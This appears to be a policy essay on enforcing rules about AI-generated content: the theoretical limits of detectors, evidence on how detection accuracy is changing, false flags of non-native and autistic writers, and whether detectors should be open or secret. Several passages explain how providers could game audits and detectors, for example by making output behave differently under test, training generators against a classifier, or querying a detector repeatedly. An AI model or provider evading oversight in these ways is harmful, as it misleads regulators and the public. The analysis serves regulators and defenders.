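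A law binding everyone could go further, but it would raise the same question about purpose. A ban on every tool that can remove a mark would cover translation programs and ordinary image editors, while sellers could avoid a ban on tools advertised for removal by changing their advertisements. The law would also have to protect researchers who remove marks to test them, since independent tests are one of the main checks on providers' claims. Even a narrow ban would have some value because it would make the easiest tools harder to find, and casual users who copy and paste are unlikely to build their own.

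### The limits of inspection

Regulators use scores because they can't watch what everyone does. If an audit takes five people one month, an authority with 60 auditors could complete 144 a year. That would cover every organisation that had signed the marking section of the Code by November 2026, but not the millions of people who use their generators. Regulators could therefore realistically inspect the conduct of large developers, but would have to rely on complaints and a few test cases to enforce rules on individual users.

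Intent can also be difficult to prove. Volkswagen's software monitored conditions that, according to the violation notice, precisely matched the official test procedure, which is hard to explain as an accident. A generator trained to evade a classifier may contain no such obvious evidence, because its evasive behaviour is spread across billions of weights, and its developer may have meant only to clean the training data. A rule based on effects would not require proof of intent. It could, for example, forbid a provider from marking output less reliably in ordinary use than in tests. But it could also penalise a provider that had merely designed a poor test, so the authority would need to allow time for corrections before imposing a fine.

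The law cannot reach many users, such as someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer and posts the result from an anonymous account, perhaps in another country. Wang and colleagues suggest searching the whole chain of events leading to harm for a point where the law can intervene. Their own example is biological weapons, where a person with a dangerous design still needs materials and a laboratory. A fraudster who clones a voice still needs a bank account to receive the money, so banks may be able to stop the crime without detecting the clone. An anonymous political fake needs only an audience, so the obvious place to stop it is the platform, which would probably use a classifier to find it.

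Audits can be gamed too. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's concern that families may avoid food stamps or public housing if a child welfare risk score counts their use, for fear of being labelled high risk. Developers may likewise stop keeping detailed training records if these can be used against them, so missing records would need their own penalty. Even with the fuel meters in European cars, the manufacturers under scrutiny collect and transmit much of the data.

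An audit report is another measure, so the calculation for the test and homework applies to it. If a day of compliance improves three measures by 2 points each, and a day of cosmetic work improves only one, the cosmetic work has to raise that one by more than 6 points to be the better use of the day. An authority that compares a developer's records with its own samples and with public complaints could therefore make gaming less worthwhile than compliance, even though each source is imperfect. That advantage disappears if a single trick can improve all three.

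## Whether a detectable difference must remain

Retraining a detector helps only if machine-made content still differs from what people make. Some people who expect enforcement to weaken think this difference will eventually vanish, and that even the newest detector will then fail. People who rely on updated classifiers need enough of the difference to remain for detection to work. Both sides can state their disagreement in terms of one number, the distance between human and machine writing.

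### The distance between two sources

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distribution of a particular model's essays differs from that of people's essays. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of essays. If 30% of the model's essays contain the word "moreover" and 5% of people's essays do, TV is at least 0.25, and the gap may be larger for some other set. A TV of 0 means the distributions are identical, and a TV of 1 means no essay could come from both.

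Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, calculates the lowest error rate a detector can achieve, even if it knows exactly how likely a human and a machine each are to produce any given essay. Like the optimal discriminator in a generative adversarial network, this detector compares the two probabilities and picks the likelier source, so it is wrong whenever the less likely source produced the essay. If half of all essays are machine-made, its error rate is (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the human and machine distributions. The error rate is 25% at a TV of 0.5 and 45% at a TV of 0.1, compared with 50% for guessing. More training data can bring a real detector's error rate closer to this minimum but not below it.

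### A ceiling on the best detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a similar limit for AUROC. Any detector flags some set of texts, and its detection rate and false positive rate are the probabilities that the machine and human lotteries give to that set. TV is the largest possible gap between two such probabilities, so the detection rate can't exceed the false positive rate plus TV. It can't exceed 1 either. The area under the highest curve that fits both limits is

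1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.5, the ceiling on AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. At a TV of 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, not much better than chance. The best detector reaches the ceiling only if every text either could have come from just one source or is equally likely under both. Otherwise it falls short, and at a TV of 0.1 its AUROC could be as low as 0.55.

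The limit is harsher at the low false positive rates a regulator would need. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector can catch at most 11% of machine text if the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1. Catching 90% would require a TV of at least 0.89.

None of this shows that TV is small or shrinking. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV falls as models improve, because more advanced models imitate human writing better. They call this assumption intuitive but hard to test, and support it with two experiments. In the first, small neural networks learned to produce invented three-token sequences from a known source, so the researchers could calculate TV exactly. In the second, they compared four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with a collection of web text, after sorting the vocabulary into five groups to keep the number of possible sequences manageable.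 In both experiments, larger models came closer to the original. But all these models had learned only to imitate text, while developers also train today's chatbots to do other things.

### Many passages from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the ceiling on detector performance but object that it applies to a single passage. In their example, a social media account has a large number of posts. If they all came from the same source, small differences from human writing add up, much as a coin's slight bias becomes easy to recognise over several thousand tosses.

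They prove that the distance between sets of n independent passages is at least 1 − 2e^(−n × TV²/2). A standard inequality gives a somewhat stronger result:

TV between sets of n passages ≥ 1 − (1 − TV²)^(n/2)

The derivation uses a measure of overlap, B. For each possible passage, its probabilities under the two sources are multiplied, and B is the sum of the square roots of these products. It is 1 if the sources are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. TV is at least 1 − B, and B is at most √(1 − TV²). For independent passages the probabilities multiply, so the overlap between sets of n passages is B^n, which is at most (1 − TV²)^(n/2).

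The table starts from a TV of 0.1 for a single passage and assumes that half the sources are machines.

| Passages from one source | TV between the sets | Error rate of the best detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 45% |
| 100 | at least 0.39 | at most 30% |
| 500 | at least 0.92 | at most 4% |
| 1,000 | at least 0.99 | at most 0.3% |

Unless the difference is exactly zero, enough text will reveal it. But the amount of text needed grows with the inverse square of the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. Under the formula, the same guarantee requires 500 passages at a TV of 0.1 and 50,000 at 0.01, and few accounts have that many.

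Chakraborty and colleagues tested the idea on text from GPT-2. A simple classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.73 on single passages and 0.97 on pairs. If the scores followed bell curves and the classifier just added the two passages' scores, AUROC would rise only to about 0.81. Pairing the passages probably helped in some other way too, perhaps by giving the classifier more examples to learn from.

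### Accounts, websites and single essays

The many-samples reply suits an enforcer who judges a source rather than individual items. A platform can examine an account's last 500 posts, and an authority can collect thousands of articles from a website that claims to employ human writers, or thousands of outputs from one provider. A teacher with one essay can't do this. A longer essay gives her more evidence, but its sentences share a topic, an argument and a writer, so they are far from independent. As Schnell points out, extra text can't make the best possible detector worse, but it may not make it much better.

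He suggests that the teacher get new evidence by questioning the student, such as by asking why the essay uses a certain example or whether the argument still holds under a new assumption. This tests whether the student understands the essay, which may be what the teacher really wanted to know.

An account's passages may not be independent either. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to passages that come in related groups, such as several on one topic, where ρ measures how strongly earlier passages in a group predict the next. The detector needs more passages when the dependence is stronger. The proof also requires the dependence to be weak compared with TV. With a TV of 0.1 and groups of ten passages, ρ has to stay below about 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1. Above that, the theorem doesn't guarantee detection for any number of passages.

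An account may also mix human and machine posts. If a machine wrote only a fifth of them, the distance between the account's posts and human writing is a fifth of what it would be if a machine had written them all. An enforcer would then need 25 times as many posts to detect the difference.

A more serious problem is that 500 posts by one person all share her habits, so they are not independent samples of human writing. If she happens to write like the model, each further post repeats the same misleading evidence, and the detector's estimated probability that the posts are machine-written keeps rising.

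Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human writing, since genre, age, education and native language all change it. He cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues (2023), who ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written, and all seven flagged 18 of them. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained machine-written words. Those detectors are long out of date. Schnell also describes a study by Jiang and colleagues (2024), who built detectors specifically for essays from an American graduate admissions test. These detectors separated human from machine-written essays almost perfectly and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native writers. The two results are compatible, because Jiang and colleagues compared essays with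 others written for the same test. A platform could do something similar by comparing an account's recent posts with any its owner wrote before language models were common.

### Whether generators are approaching human writing

Developers of commercial chatbots first train a base model to predict text, most of it written by people. They then tune it to follow instructions and to give answers that score well with human or automated raters. The initial training should reduce the total variation distance (TV) between human and generated text. There is no particular reason to expect tuning to reduce it further, and much of the evidence suggests that tuning increases it.

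*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared models with human writing on several dimensions of style. A base model, Llama 3.1, matched human writing best overall, and the oldest base model in the comparison did very well on a dimension where most others failed. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises a study in which tuned models used present participial clauses (such as "smiling at the crowd") two to five times as often as people did, and GPT-4o used "camaraderie" more than a hundred times as often. Base Llama models were closer to human text.

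Newer models do not always write more like people. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared four ChatGPT models with 240 people on six measures of vocabulary. All four models differed from the people, and the two newer ones, o4-mini and 4.5, differed most. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven tuned models on five kinds of language. None, small or large, reproduced the human mix of linguistic features, even with up to three human examples to follow.

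This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary progress will make TV vanish, but a weaker reason to expect the difference to last once a fine depends on it. The habits are by-products of training for other goals, and developers have had little reason to remove them. Sadasivan and colleagues note that someone could train a model specifically to imitate a particular group's writing. Where a rule requires AI-generated content to be marked, a watermark adds a difference on purpose, so detection need not depend on such habits.

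### Newer models when nobody hides anything

TV is at least a detector's detection rate minus its false positive rate, so every successful detector sets a lower limit on TV. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram made no errors on human and plain AI passages, which implies a TV between them of about 0.98 or more, even allowing for sampling error. In 2026, the AUROC ceiling is therefore not yet a practical obstacle to detecting ordinary, undisguised English prose from well-known models.

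A missed text doesn't show that TV is small, because a better detector might have caught it. For example, *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, Pangram 3.2 classified 66% of the model's scientific abstracts as fully human, although nobody had tried to disguise them. It still classified all 100 human abstracts correctly. A later version, 3.3.2, did much better, presumably because Pangram had added text from new models to its training data. So the difference was there from the start, but the older version hadn't learned to recognise it.

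Even the later version of Pangram often missed scientific abstracts that AI had rewritten. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports miss rates ranging from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences, and the rate depended heavily on which version of a language model had done the rewriting. Pangram wrongly flagged one human abstract in 5,000. A rewritten abstract keeps its human author's content and perhaps some of the phrasing, so it may differ less from human writing than text AI wrote from scratch. Only a better detector could show how many of the misses are due to Pangram's limitations rather than to this smaller difference.

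*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between generations. Fifteen general-purpose language models each wrote 1,000 texts, typically of 150 to 300 words, and every model then classified each text as written by a person or a machine.

| Models acting as detectors | Missed: text by 2023 to early 2024 models | Missed: text by 2024–25 models | Missed: text by 2026 models | Human text wrongly flagged |
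|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

Text by the 2026 models was harder for the two newer groups of detectors to identify, but the detectors improved far more than the generators did. The best detector, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 99.2% accuracy. It scored 94.2% on its own writing and at least 98.6% on text from each of the other 14 models. The human texts came from a public dataset, so newer models may have seen some of them in training, which would inflate their scores. The progress that makes models better writers also seems to make them better detectors. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) supports this with a correlation of 0.94 between a model's general capability and its accuracy at telling whether a person or an AI supplied a text's prose and ideas.

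Some trends in detectability mostly reflect what a detector was trained on. *LLMTrace* (2025) found that newer generators were, if anything, slightly easier to detect, and attributed this to a shortage of older, smaller models in the detector's training data. Detection can also become harder when the technology changes. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) reports a sharp rise in misses when detectors built for ordinary language models, which predict one token after another, were applied to text from diffusion models, which use a fundamentally different method.

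Average results hide differences that appear at strict thresholds. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested detectors on mathematical proofs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector that reads the typesetting code caught 93.8% of proofs by frontier models and 92.0% of those by open-source models. At 0.001%, it caught 67.8% of the frontier models' proofs and 74.5% of the open-source models' proofs. A regulator that scans millions of items might need the stricter setting, where the frontier models' proofs were harder to catch.

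Detection results are also worse outside English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 caught 71% of the machine text in a non-English benchmark. It flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period in which the researchers treat flags as detector errors.

For images, the trend is less favourable to detectors. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested six detection systems on images from X posts with Community Notes, which are user-written fact-checks. From 2023 to 2025, detection rates fell for all six, while false positive rates stayed fairly steady. GPT-5-mini, one of the six, caught 55% of AI images overall and wrongly flagged 15% of non-AI images. The study used the same systems on every year's images, so the decline could be due to unfamiliar generators or to greater realism. How much generated images differ from real ones also depends on the subject.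 According to *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025), generators easily learn highly structured or repetitive images and can produce nearly indistinguishable copies of them. If detection fails for good, it will probably fail first on simple content.

### What limits a content rule

The AUROC ceiling matters for origin rules, which can require different verdicts on identical texts. Most content rules require the same verdict on identical texts, so the distributions of abusive and acceptable posts don't overlap. The total variation distance between them is therefore 1, and the ceiling on AUROC is also 1. This holds however well the generator imitates people, because a perfect imitation of an abusive post is still abusive.

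The classifier's main limit is instead the gap between its training labels and the rule's meaning. Schnell observes that a classifier can be extremely accurate by its training labels even if those labels have little to do with the user's question. For example, an abuse filter trained on posts that moderators removed for insults could do very well on a test set of such posts and still miss politely worded threats. Retraining it on more of the same labels wouldn't help, because someone would first have to label threats as abuse.

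Rules about a text's origin have this problem as well as the ceiling. "AI-written" could mean that a machine chose the words, drafted the outline or supplied the argument. A student might write every sentence of an essay but work from a forbidden AI outline. A detector trained to recognise machine-written prose would correctly pass that essay, even though the student broke the rule.

Disagreement among the people who apply a content rule also limits how well a classifier can enforce it. Suppose that qualified judges all agree on 80% of posts and split 70 to 30 on the rest. A classifier that always gives the majority verdict will agree with a randomly chosen judge 94% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7), and no classifier can do better. A developer could still report 100% accuracy by testing against the majority verdict, which hides the disagreement. A regulator can reduce the disagreement by rewriting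 the rule more precisely or publishing decisions on borderline cases. Until then, developers can exploit the disagreement. If a generator learned to produce only disputed posts, the highest possible agreement would drop to 70%, and whether the developer paid a fine could depend on which judge heard the case.

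## Whether detectors should be open or secret

To exploit a classifier's mistakes, a developer must first find them, and the quickest way is to submit items and see what passes. A regulator could prevent this by keeping the classifier secret. But then the public couldn't use it to check content, and a person whose work it flagged couldn't test whether it was right.

Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) write in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* that a detector becomes easier to circumvent as it becomes more accessible. They consulted ten people from the media, technology companies and human rights work, and ranked ways of releasing a detector by how much each exposes it. A trained model that anyone can download is the most exposed, because a developer can train a generator against it directly. A service that answers unlimited queries is the next most exposed. Publishing a detector's design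 without the trained weights exposes it less, since an evader needs data and computing power to rebuild it. Services for vetted users and detectors that their owners never mention are the least exposed.

Someone with unlimited queries can defeat even an accurate detector. Leibowicz and colleagues calculate that about 1,000 altered copies of a video could be enough to beat one that is 99.9% accurate. This assumes that each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. It might take more attempts if the copies are nearly identical, or fewer if the person learns from each result.

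But keeping a weak detector secret doesn't make it accurate. In a 2020 competition funded by Facebook, the entry that did best on videos made for the contest classified about 83% of them correctly, but only about 57% of real users' videos, even though nobody had designed those to evade it.

The dilemma hardly arises for signed metadata, because being able to check a signature doesn't help anyone forge one.

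### How repeated tests wear out a benchmark

A regulator that tests companies' systems on hidden items can lose the benefit of hiding them if it reports too many scores. Blum and Hardt analysed this problem for machine learning competitions in *The Ladder* (2015). Entrants submit labels for a set of test items, and the organiser compares them with the hidden correct labels and publishes a score.

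Suppose there are 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels and an entrant submits sets of random answers. Each set will score about 50%, typically give or take 0.8 percentage points. If the entrant keeps only the sets that score above 50% and takes their majority answer for each item, their small advantages add up. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random sets are enough to build an entry that scores about 61% on these labels, though it would do no better than chance on new ones.

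Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score, rounded, only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the entrant sees the old score again. With a margin of 2 points and a previous best error rate of 20%, an entrant who gets 19.2% sees 20% again, while one who gets 17.3% sees 18%.

Since an error rate can't fall below zero, a 2-point margin allows about 50 new scores at most, however many entries someone submits. This limits how much the entrant can learn. Let n be the number of test items, k the number of submissions and η the margin. Blum and Hardt show that the exchange can lead to at most about (4k/η)^(1/η + 2) different entries. The test set has to give a fair score to all of these, which it does to within roughly √(log(k/η)/(ηn)). A wider margin reduces this error but makes the reported scores coarser. The best compromise makes the two effects about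 equal, which gives

error with the Ladder ≤ constant × (log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

If the organiser reports full scores, an attacker can push the error to at least a constant times √(k/n). No method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times √(log k/n). The table uses natural logarithms and a benchmark of 10,000 items. It leaves out the constants, so it shows how each error grows but not which is larger.

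| Submissions | Full scores, under attack | Ladder, worst case | Limit for any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Going from 10 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the error by about 32 with full scores and by about 1.2 with the Ladder. A regulator can probably report full scores safely if it allows each company only a few official tests a year, but it needs something like the Ladder if companies may test every candidate version.

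The guarantee requires a large test set. By Blum and Hardt's full formula, a regulator would need roughly 350,000 test items to be 95% confident that a reported score was within five points of the truth after 1,000 submissions. In their simulated attack, however, 4,000 labels were enough for the Ladder to keep the bias small. They also used the Ladder to rerun a real contest on the competition platform Kaggle, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and the rankings hardly changed. Entrants had overfitted very little even with full scores, so ordinary use doesn't always make a test set unreliable.

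The Ladder would need some changes for use in regulation. The number of items required grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), so a company testing through ten subsidiaries could require ten times as many. The Ladder also repeats the old score when a new version is worse, so the regulator would have to keep a private record of the real score.

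A larger problem is that the Ladder protects the test items but not the scoring. If the items are prompts and a classifier scores the answers, the Ladder keeps the reported score close to the score the classifier would give across all such prompts, so a generator that has learned the classifier's weaknesses would still pass.

### What the Code opens and what it restricts

The EU's Code of Practice (Bontcheva and colleagues) mostly favours openness. Sub-measure 2.1.1 requires providers to offer their detectors for free, although providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if the detector is expensive to run. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups always get free, unlimited access.

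A provider may publish a specification, distribute a program or run an online service. These differ greatly in how easy they are to game, because nobody can limit or monitor queries to a program on the user's own computer. For online services, Measure 3.3 only encourages rate limits, though Sub-measure 2.1.3 requires good cybersecurity practice where uncontrolled access could compromise the marks. The provider must delete submitted content immediately after checking it and may keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs. This protects privacy but may prevent the provider from noticing that a user is submitting many versions of the same picture.

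Sub-measure 2.1.2 lets providers offer detectors for plain-text watermarks only to verified experts with a legitimate need, and Measure 2.2 allows the same for forensic detectors. The stated reason is that these tools are less reliable and could mislead the public. As a side effect, the restriction keeps casual evaders away from them. It lasts only until better detectors become the state of the art.

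Educational organisations count as expert users, but students don't. A university could therefore run a watermark check that the student it accuses can't repeat. Under the Code, whoever runs the check can download a signed result with a timestamp and a fingerprint of the text. The result must also indicate, where feasible, whether it came from metadata, a watermark or forensic detection. The student could use this record to confirm what the detector reported about her exact essay, but not whether the result was correct.

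### What secrecy costs

A plagiarism checker can show the passage that a student copied. AI detectors can't provide such evidence, so nobody can cross-check their verdicts, as *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) points out. A student who is told only that her essay scored 0.93 has no factual claim to answer. To contest the score, she would at least need to know which version of the detector produced it, what the threshold was and how often the detector wrongly flags writing like hers.

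Publishing error rates for different kinds of writing would help someone defending flagged work much more than it would help an evader. Individual verdicts are harder to disclose safely. Leibowicz and colleagues rank immediate action against a specific item as the strongest signal to an evader, and they consider the signal weak when the response is delayed and doesn't identify the item. But people can't defend an item without knowing which one was flagged, so a fair procedure inevitably gives evaders some information.

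Secrecy can also increase the regulator's error rate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as a classifier's error when people respond to their best guess about it, minus its error when they respond to the classifier itself. If the difference is positive, publishing the classifier would make it more accurate.

In the earlier threshold example, flagging everything above 0.25 made no mistakes only because honest authors whose work scored between 0.25 and 0.5 revised it to pass. If the threshold is secret, those authors don't know they need to revise, and the classifier could wrongly flag up to half of all compliant items.

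Ghalme and colleagues tested how secrecy affects a classifier's accuracy, using 20,222 loan requests from an American lending site and simulated applicants who had to work out the rule from other people's results. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few results, and by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. When applicants had few results to learn from, the classifier turned down about half of the qualified applicants it would have approved if they had known the rule. Applicants with few connections on the site were at a particular disadvantage.

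These results depend on the lender using a classifier designed for people who know its rule, then keeping that rule secret. A regulator that set its threshold without expecting authors to adjust would avoid this particular mistake. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where secrecy reduced the error.

Secrets also leak, usually first to people with the right connections. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German campaign that collected people's credit records to reconstruct a secret scoring formula. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes research finding that when people learn about a rule from the examples of others like themselves, unequal access to those examples makes outcomes unfair across groups.

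Some companies can also get better access to a test than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, let a small group of providers test several versions privately and submit only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. If a regulator gave some companies private access to its classifier, they could choose their best version in the same way, an advantage their competitors wouldn't have.

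### People whom detectors wrongly flag

Outsiders discovered many of the mistakes detectors make because they were able to query the detectors. In the best-known example, the test described earlier, detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of essays by non-native English speakers. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, also ran the detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and found an average false-positive rate of about 5%. The rate rose to 57% when they had ChatGPT simplify the essays' vocabulary.

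That suggested plain, predictable wording was the cause, although a machine had also chosen some of the words in the simplified essays. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already old at the time.

In *Style as a Confound*, a much larger test, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided comparing different groups of writers by pairing each of 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers with a version corrected by a professional editor. They ran 13 publicly available detectors on these texts without adjusting the settings. The table shows results for six of the detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT.

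| Detector | Original manuscripts wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The same human editing made MAGE less likely to flag text as AI-generated and Fast-DetectGPT more likely to. An author therefore can't rely on having her English corrected to avoid being flagged, because the effect depends on which detector her publisher uses.

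The study has no comparison group of native speakers, so it doesn't measure bias against non-native ones. A low false positive rate also doesn't show how much AI text a detector would catch. The 13 detectors didn't include the commercial products that did well in the independent tests described earlier. One of the three authors works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

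Chambers and Kelley looked for a similar problem among autistic writers, some of whom had reported false accusations. They ran OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 text on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. When they kept only longer posts and cut each to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. This last gap is statistically significant but amounts to about 50 extra flags per 10,000 posts. The researchers had to infer who was autistic from the forum, and some of the newer posts may have been AI-generated.

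The RoBERTa detector that Park and colleagues tested appears to be the same OpenAI program. It flagged 93% of academic manuscripts but fewer than 2% of Reddit posts, so a single false positive rate is of little use unless it was measured on the type of writing in dispute.

It is less clear how often false flags lead to accusations. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Twice as many Black teenagers reported this as white or Latino ones. These are the teenagers' own accounts, and some accusations may have come from a teacher's suspicion rather than a detector.

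### How evasion makes a flag less reliable

Successful evasion also increases the share of flags that fall on people who followed the rule. Suppose 5% of a million items break the rule, and the classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 45,000 of the 50,000 violations and wrongly flags 9,500 of the 950,000 compliant items, so about 17% of the flagged items are compliant. If evasion cuts the detection rate to 20%, the classifier catches only 10,000 violations but still flags 9,500 compliant items, which now make up about 49% of all flags.

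The detector flags as many innocent people as before, but a flag is now much weaker evidence. An authority that keeps treating flags as it did before will be wrong about nearly half of the people it penalises. The table shows the same calculation for other false positive rates.

| False positive rate | Innocent items flagged | Share of flags that are innocent, 90% detection | Share of flags that are innocent, 20% detection |
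|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 2% | 9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 17% | 49% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 51% | 83% |

A regulator that lowers its threshold to catch more evaders could move from the middle row towards the bottom one. The bottom row could also describe one group of writers whose style the classifier often mistakes for a machine's, while the average rate of such mistakes across all writers stays close to 1%.

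Innocent people can therefore benefit from secrecy as well as from openness. If publishing a detector reduces its detection rate from 90% to 20%, every flag becomes less trustworthy. But keeping it secret still leaves 9,500 innocent authors under suspicion and makes it harder for them to clear themselves.

### Between open and secret

A regulator can publish what it tests for and hide the items it tests with. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, keeps its assessment standard, which describes the hazards and how to judge a model's responses, separate from its test prompts. A regulator could publish a similar standard with some example prompts and hide the rest. Companies would then know what they had to achieve, and outsiders could debate whether the standard was right. AILuminate uses several language models together to judge responses, and people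 rate a small share of those responses as a check. Such human ratings could expose a generator that had learned to fool the automatic judges, which the Ladder can't do.

A regulator could also release its detectors after a delay. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) describes a proposal to give selected organisations a detector's code immediately and publish it 6 to 12 months later. A regulator that regularly retrains its detector could publish each version after replacing it, so that people flagged by that version could test it. But a retired detector may share weaknesses with its successor, as Pathak and Dufour's classifiers of the same design did.

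Leibowicz and colleagues propose varying access to detectors by how much the user needs it. A small trusted group would use the strongest detectors sparingly, while journalists and civil society groups would get weaker ones, with limits on queries, through organisations that vet users. Potentially very harmful items could go on to the stronger detectors. Unless someone funds the vetting organisations, many people who need the tools might not get them.

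Drawing a detector at random from a pool makes evasion less predictable. If an item can fool four of five detectors, it has an 80% chance of passing. Those odds may satisfy someone submitting a single essay, but a company that publishes 1,000 such items should expect about 200 flags. Running all five detectors on everything would catch all of these items, but the detectors' false alarms would add up, which a random draw avoids.

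The disadvantage of drawing a detector at random is that two people could submit the same text and get different verdicts. The detectors would also need similar error rates on the type of writing in question. In Park and colleagues' test, a manuscript's chance of a false flag would have depended almost entirely on which detector was drawn. The regulator should draw only once for each published item, because an evader who could keep resubmitting it would eventually get a detector that passed it.

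Whichever detector a regulator uses, it can treat a flag as a reason to investigate instead of as a verdict. Suppose investigators clear 90% of the innocent people flagged and confirm 80% of the violators. At the original detection rate of 90%, the regulator would penalise 950 innocent people and 36,000 violators, so fewer than 3% of its penalties would be mistaken, compared with 17% if it penalised everyone flagged. If evasion cut the detection rate to 20%, about 11% of penalties would be mistaken instead of 49%.

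The first case requires 54,500 inquiries. At an hour each, that is a year's work for about 30 people, and a serious inquiry could take much longer. Investigators also need evidence besides the detector's score, such as drafts, a document's editing history or a student's answers to questions about her essay. If they mostly defer to the score, they will clear far fewer than 90% of the innocent people they investigate.
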